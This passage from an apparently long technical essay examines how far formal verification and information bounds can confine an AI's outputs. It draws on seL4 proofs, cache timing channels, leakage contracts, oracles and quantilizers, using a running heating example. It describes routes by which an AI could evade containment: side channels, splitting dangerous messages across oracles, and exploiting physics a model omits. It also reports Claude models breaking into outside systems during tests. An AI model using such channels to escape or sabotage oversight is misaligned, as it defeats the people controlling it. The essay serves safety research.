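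The two-flat calculation gives such a distance. Suppose flat 2 never falls below 20 °C when flat 1 is at 22 °C, and the owner requires at least 18 °C. If the AI chooses 17 °C for flat 1, the margin falls from 2 degrees to no less than 1, so the robustness is at least one half. If the owner required 19.5 °C, the same 1-degree shift could leave flat 2 too cold.

| Measure | Result for flat 2 | Limitation |
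|---|---|---|
| Label rules (Nguyen and colleagues) | violation | the same for any exchange rate above zero |
| Number of possible values (Rothstein Morris and colleagues) | up to 2^k after k days | ignores how far apart the values are |
| Detectability (Weerakkody and colleagues) | up to 2 per reading | depends on the thermometer |
| Share of safety margin kept (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) | at least one half | depends on the chosen limit |
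| Largest difference | 1 degree | needs a separate judgement of whether 1 degree matters |

For confinement, the largest difference is the best starting point because it does not depend on sensor quality or on a definition of harm. The owner can then compare it with the limits that matter to the tenants.

### Small differences and switches

The 1-degree limit assumes that flat 2's heating is fixed. If a perfect thermostat kept flat 2 at exactly 20 °C, the schedule would have no effect on its temperature, but the heater would have to replace the heat lost through the wall. On a freezing day, lowering flat 1 from 22 to 17 °C would raise flat 2's heating needs from 7.8 to 8.3 degrees an hour, or about 6%. The schedule would then affect the tenant's electricity bill instead of the temperature, and a proof that leaves the bill out of H would not cover this effect.

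An ordinary thermostat can enlarge differences that the wall has reduced. Suppose it turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. A slight change in flat 1 makes flat 2 warm and cool at slightly different speeds, so the two runs gradually get out of step. Eventually flat 2 can be at 21 °C in one run and 19 °C in the other, even if flat 1 differs by only a tenth of a degree. A proof for this system could use the thermostat's limits to bound the temperature, but it couldn't rely on the calculation for fixed heating.

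Switches can also restore exact noninterference. Suppose flat 2 has a heat detector that closes the fire door at 60 °C. On an ordinary day, the flat stays far below that temperature under every schedule, so a 1-degree shift has no effect on the door. But if a fire warms the flat by 10 degrees a minute, starting 1 degree cooler means the detector goes off about six seconds later. The separate queues guarantee that heater commands don't delay the door command, but they can't prevent this delay, because it occurs before the detector sends that command.

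The equations for the two flats leave out another switch, the breaker in the basement. If the schedule trips it on a freezing day when both flats are at 20 °C, flat 2 loses its heating, cools by 1 degree in about eight minutes, and keeps cooling well past the limit the proof established.

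## Side channels and the level at which a proof holds

Proofs about the controller's software leave out much of the computer that runs it, just as the engineers' equations leave out the circuit breaker. The proof for separate queues treats each tick as a single step, but a real processor carries out a tick as many smaller operations, and the time they take depends partly on which programs ran before. A noninterference proof covers only the states and steps in its model of the machine, so an AI output can still have effects through lower-level details that the model leaves out.

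### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-documented case is seL4, the small kernel that could keep the heater's program apart from the fire door's. The 2013 paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents the first machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The theorem applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, not just to a simplified description of them.

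The kernel divides the software into partitions and gives each one fixed time slots in a fixed order. Suppose an AI-written heating program runs in one partition and the fire door's program in another. The proof holds even if every program is malicious, they all cooperate, and they know the kernel's code and configuration.

The property, called nonleakage, compares two states s and t of the whole system. If s and t agree on the scheduler's data, on partition p, and on every partition that the policy allows to send information to p during the n steps after s, then p's contents are the same in both cases after n steps. So if the policy has no path from the AI's partition to the door's, the AI's partition can contain any program and any data without affecting the door's memory.

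Unlike the purge, nonleakage doesn't hide that another partition ran, because the fixed schedule already reveals it. The proof reduces whole runs to single steps, as in the unwinding theorem. The proof took 51 person-months and 27,756 lines.

Murray and colleagues list their assumptions, which show what the building's engineers would have to check for themselves:

| Assumption | What could happen in the building if it is false |
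|---|---|
| The system starts with the permissions in the policy and no others | The AI's program starts with access to the door's memory |
| Only the timer can interrupt a running program | A device that the AI uses interrupts the door's program |
| No partition can delete the last reference to an object that crosses a boundary | The effect of a deletion reveals what another partition holds |
| Devices cannot write to memory directly | The AI's program gets a network card to overwrite the door's memory |
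| Partitions have no link through outside devices | The AI's program reaches the door's program through a shared disk |
| The compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all behave as specified | Almost anything |

The attempt to prove the theorem exposed the problem with deletion. seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting a reference depends on which references the others hold. Keeping a spare copy of each such reference where no partition can reach it fixes this.

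The assumption about outside links plays the same role as Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity, and a simple mistake can make it false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet.

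The hardware assumption can fail even when the chip works as designed. Murray and colleagues give the example of someone adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage locations inside the processor) and forgetting to clear them when the kernel switches partitions. One partition could then leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because neither the kernel nor the model refers to those registers.

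The model also has no clock finer than the timer's ticks. The AI's program could start a long system call just before its slot ends, and the kernel would not switch partitions until the call finished or reached a point where it could pause. The door's program would start late, but the theorem would still be true because the model does not represent that delay. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing system calls near the end of a slot, which requires a reliable limit on how long a call can take.

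Hardware left out of a model has already undermined a finished verification. Processors have caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Researchers had verified the isolation between components using a model without caches, and *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes how cache effects could break that isolation. The repair was to include the data caches in the statement of the security property and redo the verification.

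### When an implementation fills in the details

Murray and colleagues did most of their reasoning about a shorter specification of the kernel, then transferred the result to the C code. An earlier proof had shown that the code refines the specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. Refinement preserves ordinary properties of single runs, but Clarkson and Schneider's work on hyperproperties showed that it can destroy noninterference.

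In the earlier example, the specification let flat 2's heater start at either 6:00 or 6:10, whatever flat 1's first setting was. A deterministic program has to pick one time for each of the eight settings. The specification allows all 2^8 = 256 ways of doing this, but all except two (always 6:00 and always 6:10) make the start time depend on flat 1's setting. The FREEDM repair carries the same risk because it relies on a free choice by the controller.

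Murray and colleagues dealt with this by removing from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. If the specification allows exactly one result in each state, and that result is the same in two states that differ only in the AI's data, a correct implementation must return the same result in both.

Removing the open choices from the specification took about 23 of the 51 person-months. In several places, a visible decision depended on details of the kernel's memory that the specification omitted. The specification left each of these decisions open, so the proof failed there until Murray and colleagues added the missing detail. The method therefore catches hidden state that affects the kernel's visible decisions, but it cannot catch the forgotten registers, because the kernel never reads them.

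### Bringing time into the proof

Engineers can't remove the open choices from a description of a processor's caches, because manufacturers leave the order of memory accesses and the rules for replacing cached data unspecified so that they can change them in later designs. These details affect timing, since fetching data from a cache takes a few processor cycles but fetching it from main memory can take hundreds. If the AI's program fills a shared cache with its own data, the door's program runs more slowly afterwards.

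At a billion cycles per second, a delay of 300 cycles lasts 0.3 microseconds, which makes no difference to a fire door. A million such delays would add up to 0.3 seconds. Small delays matter more if the AI also wrote the receiving program, because that program could time its own work and read a message from the delays. Delays are therefore dangerous to the building mainly when a deadline is tight or a program cooperates with the AI.

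*Time Protection* (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent these effects just as they already protect memory, and tested a version of seL4 that tried to do so. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) pointed out that the approach behind seL4's verification "has no concept of time" and asked how to extend it. Time protection combines three measures:

- The kernel divides the larger caches, so that each partition has its own share.
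- At every switch between partitions, it resets the smaller caches and other hidden state that it cannot divide.
- It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition, because the reset takes longer after some programs than after others.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, by Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), turned this design into a theorem. They could not predict the exact sequence of memory accesses, so they proved the result for every sequence within the set of addresses that the kernel might touch while a partition is running. The proof requires this set to lie inside the running partition's share, except for a small amount of the kernel's own data, which is handled separately. It also requires the choice of sequence to depend only on hidden state that the running partition can already observe.

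The AI's program can then leave traces in its own share of the large caches, which the door's program never uses. The reset removes any traces it leaves in the small caches, and the wait hides any effect it has on how long the reset takes. Buckley and colleagues proved in the Isabelle proof assistant that if a kernel meets the conditions and switches partitions correctly, its confidentiality extends to this hidden state and to the time. They expect the result to still hold after refinement, because the proof covers every permitted sequence, including those that a particular implementation uses.

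The theorem applies to a single processor core and to partitions that don't communicate. It excludes memory controllers and all physical channels, such as temperature, power draw and sound.

It also depends on hardware that can perform the resets. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors in the original tests could not reset much of their hidden state, and sometimes could not switch off the feature that used it. Researchers have since added the missing functions to an open-source RISC-V processor. One new instruction resets everything inside the core and waits until a set time. Wistoff (2024) reports a slowdown of only 1.0%. Wistoff also describes a formal tool that checked the processor's design for noninterference and found three counterexamples, which the designers fixed. Researchers were still investigating channels through main memory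 and the connections between components.

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) explains why this is taking so long. The original plan was for the specification to record each address as the kernel touched it. Many existing proofs rely on an operation changing nothing, so recording addresses caused more than 685 breakages. The new plan fixes the set of addresses in advance and shows that no reference inside the kernel points outside it. That proof is in progress for the specification, and the proof for the C code will follow.

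Sison also describes a problem with one-way communication, which the building would need. Suppose the alarm system writes smoke readings into shared memory and the AI's program reads them. The policy allows information to flow from the alarm system to the AI but not back. But reading the memory changes what is in the cache, which can slow the alarm system's next access, so the AI can influence the alarm system just by reading. The kernel can close this channel by copying the data between separate areas of memory, but this adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. Sison's group is now using a cache that the kernel can divide into partitions and reset one at a time. The definition in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* can already express one-way policies, because it lets a policy specify which flows may occur and when.

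### Contracts about what a processor may reveal

Time protection separates partitions, but a program can still reveal information through its own timing, whatever the kernel does. The instruction set, which is the agreement between hardware and software, specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. A leakage contract adds a list of what each instruction may reveal through side channels. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a processor that needs 32 cycles for a division, or only 1 if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract for this processor is "every division may reveal its divisor".

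Let c(s) be the sequence of things that a program reveals under the contract when it starts in state s. Let h be the processor's hidden state at the start, and let T(s, h) be what an observer can measure, such as the moment at which each instruction finishes. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all s, t and h,

c(s) = c(t) implies T(s, h) = T(t, h).

The programmer proves that c(s) = c(t) whenever s and t differ only in secret data, which requires no knowledge of the processor's design. Together, the two results imply that the timing doesn't depend on the secret. Both runs must begin with the same hidden state, which is one more reason to reset that state when switching programs.

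Reineke writes about secrets, but the argument applies equally to untrusted data. Suppose a program averages the temperature over the last n hours, where the AI chooses n, and then sends a command to the fire door. On the example processor, the command goes out 31 cycles earlier when n is 1 than when n is 24. The contract exposes the problem because c contains a 1 in the first run and a 24 in the second. If the program always divides by 24, the AI's choice no longer affects that part of c.

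A contract can also be stricter than necessary. Dividing by 7 takes as long as dividing by 9, but a program that lets the AI choose between them fails the check. A more precise contract for the same processor would reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents a way to automatically generate contracts that are correct and reasonably precise. Its test cases included three variants of the Ibex processor. Multiplication always takes three cycles in the standard variant, but in another the time depends on the numbers being multiplied. The same program can therefore be safe on one variant and unsafe on another, although both compute the same results.

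Cryptographers relied on an informal contract of this kind for years. They considered a program safe if its secrets never affected which branch it took, which addresses it accessed, or the operands of instructions with variable timing. Researchers built tools that proved real code obeyed these rules. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that modern processors did not satisfy the contract. These processors execute some instructions early, based on a guess about what the program will do next, and a wrong guess can leave traces of data that the program was never supposed to use. The proofs were valid, but they relied on a false assumption about the hardware that almost everyone in the field had shared.

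Researchers have since proved that several small open-source processors satisfy explicit contracts, and the methods are improving. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) provides general rules for such proofs and applies them to two contracts. *Granite* (2026) divides the work into separate parts. It includes a proof for a processor that may load data speculatively, as processors vulnerable to Spectre do, and that proof holds however the memory behaves. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) gives the first proof that a multicore processor whose cores reorder instructions computes what its instruction set specifies. That result supports the hardware assumption in proofs like seL4's, but it doesn't limit what the processor reveals.

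Commercial processors cannot yet be verified, according to Reineke, because their designs are secret and probably too complex for current methods. Researchers instead test them by running programs on pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract and checking whether the measurements differ. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar tests to open designs before manufacture. Like the experiments of Tschantz and colleagues, these tests can reveal faults but do little to prove that there are none.

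Contracts can cover properties other than timing. Reineke mentions a proof that Ibex satisfies a contract about its power consumption. For the building, however, the engineers would still need a model that includes the breaker and describes what happens to the power after it leaves the socket.

### Learning about the world and affecting it

David Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* that even if there is always another physical channel, confinement is not equally hard in both directions. Someone outside a computer can use any physical method to study or disturb a computation, such as an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or electrodes on the memory. A program inside can learn only from its inputs, as long as the computer correctly carries out a deterministic calculation.

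Suppose two computers in very different buildings calculate the same function f on the same input x. Both get f(x), so the result can depend on the building only through x. This is noninterference from the physical world to the computation.

Nothing similar protects the world from the computation. The program's output affects the people who receive it, and Dalrymple thinks these effects can be hard to avoid or even notice. Running the program also leaks information in all directions through heat, magnetic fields and timing. Engineers can reduce this leakage but not eliminate it.

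Dalrymple sets two conditions for keeping an AI ignorant of a subject such as virology. First, its training data must be just as likely in a universe where the facts of that subject are completely different. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself meet this condition, but text collected from the web does not. Second, the software must have no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and must run on error-correcting memory. He stresses that neither condition is met by default.

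Commenters raised several objections:

- **Arithmetic.** Computers round numbers in particular ways, and these details reveal something about the hardware. Dalrymple replied that most of the conventions are natural enough for aliens to have chosen them too, and that engineers can filter out the arbitrary ones. The commenter answered that each convention still gives away a few bits, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need.
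- **Spectre.** This showed that code in a sandbox could learn about its surroundings. Dalrymple's answer was that such code needs a clock or something else that behaves unpredictably, and a deterministic sandbox provides neither.
- **Improvised clocks.** A program might find another source of unpredictability, such as memory errors that depend on timing, and use it as a crude clock. The commenter also called the argument somewhat circular, since ruling out all unpredictability rules out leaks by definition.
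- **Parallel computing.** Large AI systems use many processors at once, which makes their results depend on which one finishes first. Dalrymple replied that engineers can enforce a fixed order with no noticeable loss of speed, and that blockchain programs already run deterministically.
- **Cosmic rays.** These occasionally flip bits in memory. Dalrymple cited rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and an estimate of one to three million device-hours for training GPT-3.

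Those last figures imply between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the whole training run. A run a hundred times as long could have up to six, but as Dalrymple also replies, a randomly flipped bit contains no useful information about life on Earth.

The charge of circularity is partly fair, because the mathematical step is trivial and all the difficulty lies in building a truly deterministic computer. But building one is a definite engineering task with a known standard of success, whereas nobody can list all the ways a running computer affects its surroundings.

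The building's owner wants to limit what the schedule affects. Keeping the AI ignorant is easier but less useful, because ignorance only makes it harder for the AI to trip the breaker on purpose. The AI also needs data about the weather and the flats to write good heating schedules, and an agent that reads the tenants' email fails both of Dalrymple's conditions.

### Circuits that used the omitted physics

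Exploiting a physical effect doesn't require understanding it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson described using artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 logic cells of a reconfigurable chip and no clock. A program generated random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best. The final circuit worked, but it performed worse when Thompson disabled certain cells that had no wired path to the output. Those cells must have influenced the circuit through some physical effect that isn't shown in the chip's logic diagram. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

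In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the successful circuits were instead radio receivers that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

In both experiments, the search tested its candidates on real hardware, so physical effects the designers hadn't thought of could raise a candidate's score. The same could happen in the flats if the owner trains the AI by trying its schedules in the real building and rewarding low electricity bills. A schedule that trips the breaker switches off flat 2's heater, which lowers the bill, so training would favour such schedules even though neither the AI nor the engineers' model contains any description of a breaker. The verifier would approve every schedule. If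 the owner trained the AI only on a simulation without a breaker, training could not reward this effect, and the AI would trip the breaker only by chance.

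## What a limit on bits says about consequences

Engineers often can't achieve exact noninterference, but they can still try to keep an output's influence small, and one way to measure that influence is in bits. An output with at most 2^k possible values carries at most k bits, so the gate that passes one of four setpoints a day lets through at most two bits a day. How much harm two bits can do depends on what would happen if a random process chose them.

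### Measuring a leak

Researchers developed the theory to deal with secrets. Suppose the AI has read the tenant's diary and knows that flat 1 will be empty on exactly one of the next 16 evenings. A burglar who can see the wall panel considers all 16 equally likely. The AI could use the setpoint as a code, where 16 °C means the empty evening is one of the first four, 18 °C means it is one of the next four, and so on.

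The oldest measure uses Shannon entropy, H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)), to quantify the burglar's uncertainty about the evening X. The entropy starts at 4 bits and falls to 2 bits when four evenings remain. Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the average fall in entropy, which is 2 bits here.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows that Shannon leakage can be a badly misleading measure of a threat. For example, two programs might each read a random 800-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the last 101 bits. The first has the smaller Shannon leakage, about 100.2 bits against 101, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Someone who sees the second program's output has only one chance in 2^699 of guessing the rest.

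Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before any output, this is the probability of the most likely value, which Smith calls the vulnerability. After an output, it is the probability of the most likely value given that output, averaged over the possible outputs. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one. By this measure the first program leaks about 797 bits and the second leaks 101, which ranks them correctly. The burglar's chance rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a leak of 2 bits.

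A burglar might also profit from a near miss. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), study a more general measure, g-leakage, which replaces the chance of a correct guess with an expected gain. A function g(w, x) gives the gain from guess w when the secret is x. If π(x) is the probability of x beforehand and C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x, the best expected gains are:

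before = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x)

after = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

The g-leakage is log₂(after/before). If the right evening is worth 1 to the burglar and the evenings just before and after it are worth 1/2 each, the best expected gain rises from 1/8 to 1/2, again a factor of 4.

### The capacity theorem

That both burglars gained by a factor of 4 follows from a general limit. For each output y, let B(y) be the largest value of C(x, y) over all secrets x. Replacing C(x, y) with B(y) in the formula for "after" can only increase it, as long as no gain is negative. B(y) does not depend on x, so it comes out of the inner sum, and what remains is "before". Therefore

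after ≤ (Σ_y B(y)) × before.

The logarithm of Σ_y B(y) is the channel's min-capacity. Since no B(y) exceeds 1, an output with 2^k possible values has a min-capacity of at most k bits. So k bits can't raise anyone's expected gain by more than a factor of 2^k, regardless of what the secret is, what the person already knew or how they want to use the secret.

Alvim and colleagues use a cancer test to show why a limit should cover every kind of gain. The test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and one person in 125 has cancer. The min-entropy leakage is zero, because "no cancer" is the better guess even after a positive result. But if detecting a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, the test raises the expected gain by a factor of 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, the most the theorem allows.

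The limit also covers secrets that were not used to compute the output. If the burglar knows that both tenants always go away together, flat 1's setpoint also gives information about flat 2. Alvim and colleagues prove that the same capacity bounds this leak. The bound is stronger than a proof relative to a world model because nobody has to know about the connection in advance to apply it.

The theorem requires that gains never be negative. Suppose the burglar loses 1/15 for a wrong guess. The best expected profit before seeing the setpoint is then 1/16 − (15/16)(1/15) = 0. Seeing the setpoint makes it positive, so no finite factor limits the increase.

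A factor also doesn't show the probability before the increase. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals one randomly chosen password out of a thousand, each 10 bits long. This raises the chance of guessing all thousand by a factor of 2^10, from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still negligible. It raises the chance of knowing at least one person's password by the same factor, from 2^−10 to certainty.

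### When the AI chooses the bits

For confinement, the concern is what the AI can bring about by choosing its output, and a similar argument applies. Let p(m) be the probability of some event if the AI sends message m, and let p̄ be its probability if a random process picks one of the 2^k messages, each with the same chance. Then p̄ is the sum of all the p(m) divided by 2^k. No p(m) can exceed the whole sum, so

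p(m) ≤ 2^k × p̄.

The same inequality holds for expected loss, if losses are never negative. It also holds for an AI that observes the weather before choosing, because it holds in each kind of weather and therefore on average. The inequality doesn't depend on a world model, since p(m) is the probability in the real building, with the breaker in the basement.

| AI output | Bits | Largest increase over random outputs | Random-output probability that keeps an event below one in a million |
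|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 million |
| One setpoint from the gate | 2 | 4 | 1 in 4 million |
| One of 1,024 answers | 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a billion |
| A setpoint a day for 30 days | 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^−25 |
| A 24-hour schedule | 72 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^−28 |
| A text of 500 tokens | about 7,800 | about 10^2348 | about 10^−2354 |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or about 15.6 bits per token.

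The third row shows the bound working well. An event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under random messages has at most about a one-in-a-million chance when the AI chooses among 1,024 messages. But if there are only two messages and one triggers a disaster, random messages trigger it half the time, so the bound is twice one half, or 1. The bound then rules nothing out, and the AI can cause the disaster with a single bit by choosing that message. A limit on bits helps only when the chance of disaster under random messages is so low that it stays low after being multiplied by the number of possible messages.

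Longer outputs soon use up any such margin. Suppose the breaker trips whenever the schedule jumps from 16 to 23 °C at seven in the morning. A random schedule includes this jump one time in 64, and an AI can include it every day. Only six of the schedule's 72 bits matter, but nobody can know which six without knowing about the breaker.

For repeated choices, the limit on how much the expected harm can increase depends on how the harm arises. If each day's harm depends only on that day's setpoint and outside conditions, choosing setpoints for a month can raise the total expected harm by at most a factor of 4, because each day's expected harm rises by at most that much. The factor of 2^60 applies to harm that requires a particular sequence of setpoints. If a pipe bursts only after one exact pattern of 30 setpoints, random choices will almost never burst it, but an AI that knows the pattern can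 burst it with certainty.

The comparison with random output becomes almost useless for text. Random tokens are gibberish, which is about as safe as a message can be. Any particular 500-token text has a 2^−7800 chance of being produced at random, but a language model can write it on the first attempt.

The owner still has to find out how safe random outputs are. If an event never occurs in N independent random trials, the owner can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials, or eight million years at one a day. Testing each of the 1,024 messages three million times would take about as many trials and would check the one-in-a-million limit directly, so the bound saves no testing. The bound is more useful when the owner has another reason to think random outputs are harmless,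 such as a heater that physically can't exceed a safe temperature.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

An oracle, in AI safety, is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that it wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually get someone to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. (Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the AI's motives instead of its list of answers.)

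They think a plain "yes" or "no" is highly unlikely to lead to an escape. That seems right for most questions, but how short a dangerous message can be depends on what people have decided to do with the answer. If the building's manager asks whether to disconnect the smoke alarms and intends to follow the answer, one bit is enough to get them disconnected. A useful check on any yes-or-no question is whether it would be acceptable to decide it by flipping a coin.

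Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose 5 bits is the longest message the designers trust, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose using questions whose parts can be checked separately, and rewarding and shutting down the first oracle before asking the second.

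This changes the first oracle's incentive, since it would now lose its reward if it gave half of a dangerous message, but people still end up with a 10-bit answer. A second condition is that an oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to plan a harmful series. These conditions may be sensible, but they are assumptions about what the AI wants, which the 2^k bound does not need. In the case of the gate, an AI that cared only about tonight's reward would have no motive to burst a pipe in 30 days' time, although it would still be able to.

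A short answer can also be self-fulfilling. If investors trust an oracle that names next week's best-performing share, they will buy that share. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst kind for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle is then choosing the outcome more than predicting it. For questions about which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, and rewarding the oracle according to the difference in their results.

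### Quantilizers

Uniformly random outputs are often a poor standard. A random heating schedule jumps up and down all day, so it may be more dangerous than anything a person would write. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of actions that people already consider reasonably safe. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as choosing a random action from the top n% of that distribution, ranked by expected utility.

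Suppose the manager has kept a thousand past schedules with the bills that followed, and one of them tripped the breaker. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks them by cost and picks at random from the cheapest hundred. Tripping the breaker lowers the bill, so the bad schedule is probably among that hundred. If it is, the quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred. An AI that minimised the bill might pick it every time, while copying a past schedule at random would trip the breaker one time in a thousand.

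If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, a q-quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. This guarantees that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. No other method with the same expected score can guarantee a smaller multiple. If a method chooses some action r times as often as the base distribution does, and all the cost lies in that action, the expected cost rises by a factor of r. Among methods that keep this factor to at most 1/q for every action, a quantilizer gets the best expected score because it puts as much probability as possible on the highest-scoring actions.

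The 2^k bound has the same form, with 1/q = 2^k and random messages as the base distribution. This suggests a better way to use two bits, in which the manager could draw four past schedules at random and let the AI choose one. The heater would still get a full 24-hour schedule, with the AI contributing only two bits. The bad schedule has at most a 4-in-1,000 chance of being in the draw, so the AI can't trip the breaker more often than that by choosing it.

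One objection is that an AI told to settle for "good enough" might build another AI that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do so if building a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. In the same announcement, MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends heavily on specifying that distribution well, and reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that picks a schedule each day for 30 days can make a particular sequence up to 10^30 times as likely as under the base distribution, which is a weaker limit than the gate's 2^60.

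A different weakness appears when the hidden effects include benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into a score U the designers wrote down and a part I they left out. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least −k in the base distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected U minus k/q. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only straightforward imitation has a guarantee.

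For example, suppose half of the past schedules dry out a damp wall, which is worth £10 to the owner, and the other half cause £10 of mould, so the omitted effects average zero. If the schedules that cause mould are the cheap ones, a quantilizer costs the owner £10 every time, which is more than any multiple of that average. The capacity theorem failed in the same way when the burglar could lose money.

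Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the written score was misleading. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but got points for leaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned high scores but did the real tasks badly, and quantilizers did better on all three. A 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball, the only task that met the theory's conditions. These were approximate quantilizers that had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that a quantilizer built in practice can fall well short of the theory. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that a fully general AI's actions could have large unforeseen effects in both directions, in which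 case only imitation is safe in theory.

### Information and causal strength

A bit count can also mismeasure influence itself. Flat 1's setpoint and flat 2's heating can carry information about each other just because both depend on the weather. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing et al., 2012) argues from simple cases like this that mutual information does not in general measure causal strength.

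In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed an alternative called information flow, which builds on Pearl's interventions. In the simplest case, one sets X at random, giving each value its usual frequency, and measures the mutual information between X and Y in that experiment. For the two flats, the information flow is zero, because setting flat 1's heating at random breaks its link with the weather.

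For their own measure, Janzing and colleagues cut the causal arrow from X to Y and feed Y an independent copy of X with the same distribution. The arrow's strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that this measure doesn't distinguish information that X generates from information that X passes on. If the AI's setpoint always follows the weather forecast, the arrow from the setpoint to the heater can be strong even though the AI adds no information of its own. For confinement the distinction hardly matters, since a different setpoint would still change the heater.

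A greater difficulty is that both measures depend on how often X takes each value. If the AI has requested 20 °C every night for a year, both are zero, because a copy of a constant is the same constant. The AI could still request 16 °C tomorrow. Covering everything the AI might do requires taking the maximum over all probability distributions of X, which for the gate is again two bits.

Even a perfect measure of causal strength would not measure harm. A bit that switches a hall light has the same causal strength as a bit that switches off the fire alarm. GIF, which traces flow through a language model, also measures the amount of influence, so a high score doesn't mean the influence was harmful.

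### A limit on control

Physics supplies one more limit on what information can do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, that is, narrow down the states it might be in. They compared open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which looks first. If X is the system's initial state and C is the state of the controller, they proved that

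ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy and I(X; C) is the mutual information that the controller gains by looking. Each bit it gathers is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. (ΔH_open is the best that a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes explicit.)

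Suppose the fire door is equally likely to be open or closed, and a single button switches its position. Without seeing the door, a controller can't reduce the uncertainty about its position by pressing the button. One bit of information is enough to tell the controller whether the door is open, so it can press the button only when necessary and leave the door in a known position. The entropy of the door's position then falls from one bit to zero, which is the largest reduction the limit allows. Touchette and Lloyd use an equivalent example with an abstract two-state system.

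The limit matters most for unstable systems. If every available action lets small differences between states double at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Restricting what an AI can observe could therefore prevent it from steering such a system precisely, although the AI could still disturb the system.

The limit gives the building little protection because it restricts what the AI gains by observing, not what its output can do. With a button that always opens the door, the AI can remove all the uncertainty without looking. The theorem also treats every known state alike, so leaving the door closed during a fire reduces the entropy by one bit, just as leaving it open does. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

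## People who read the output

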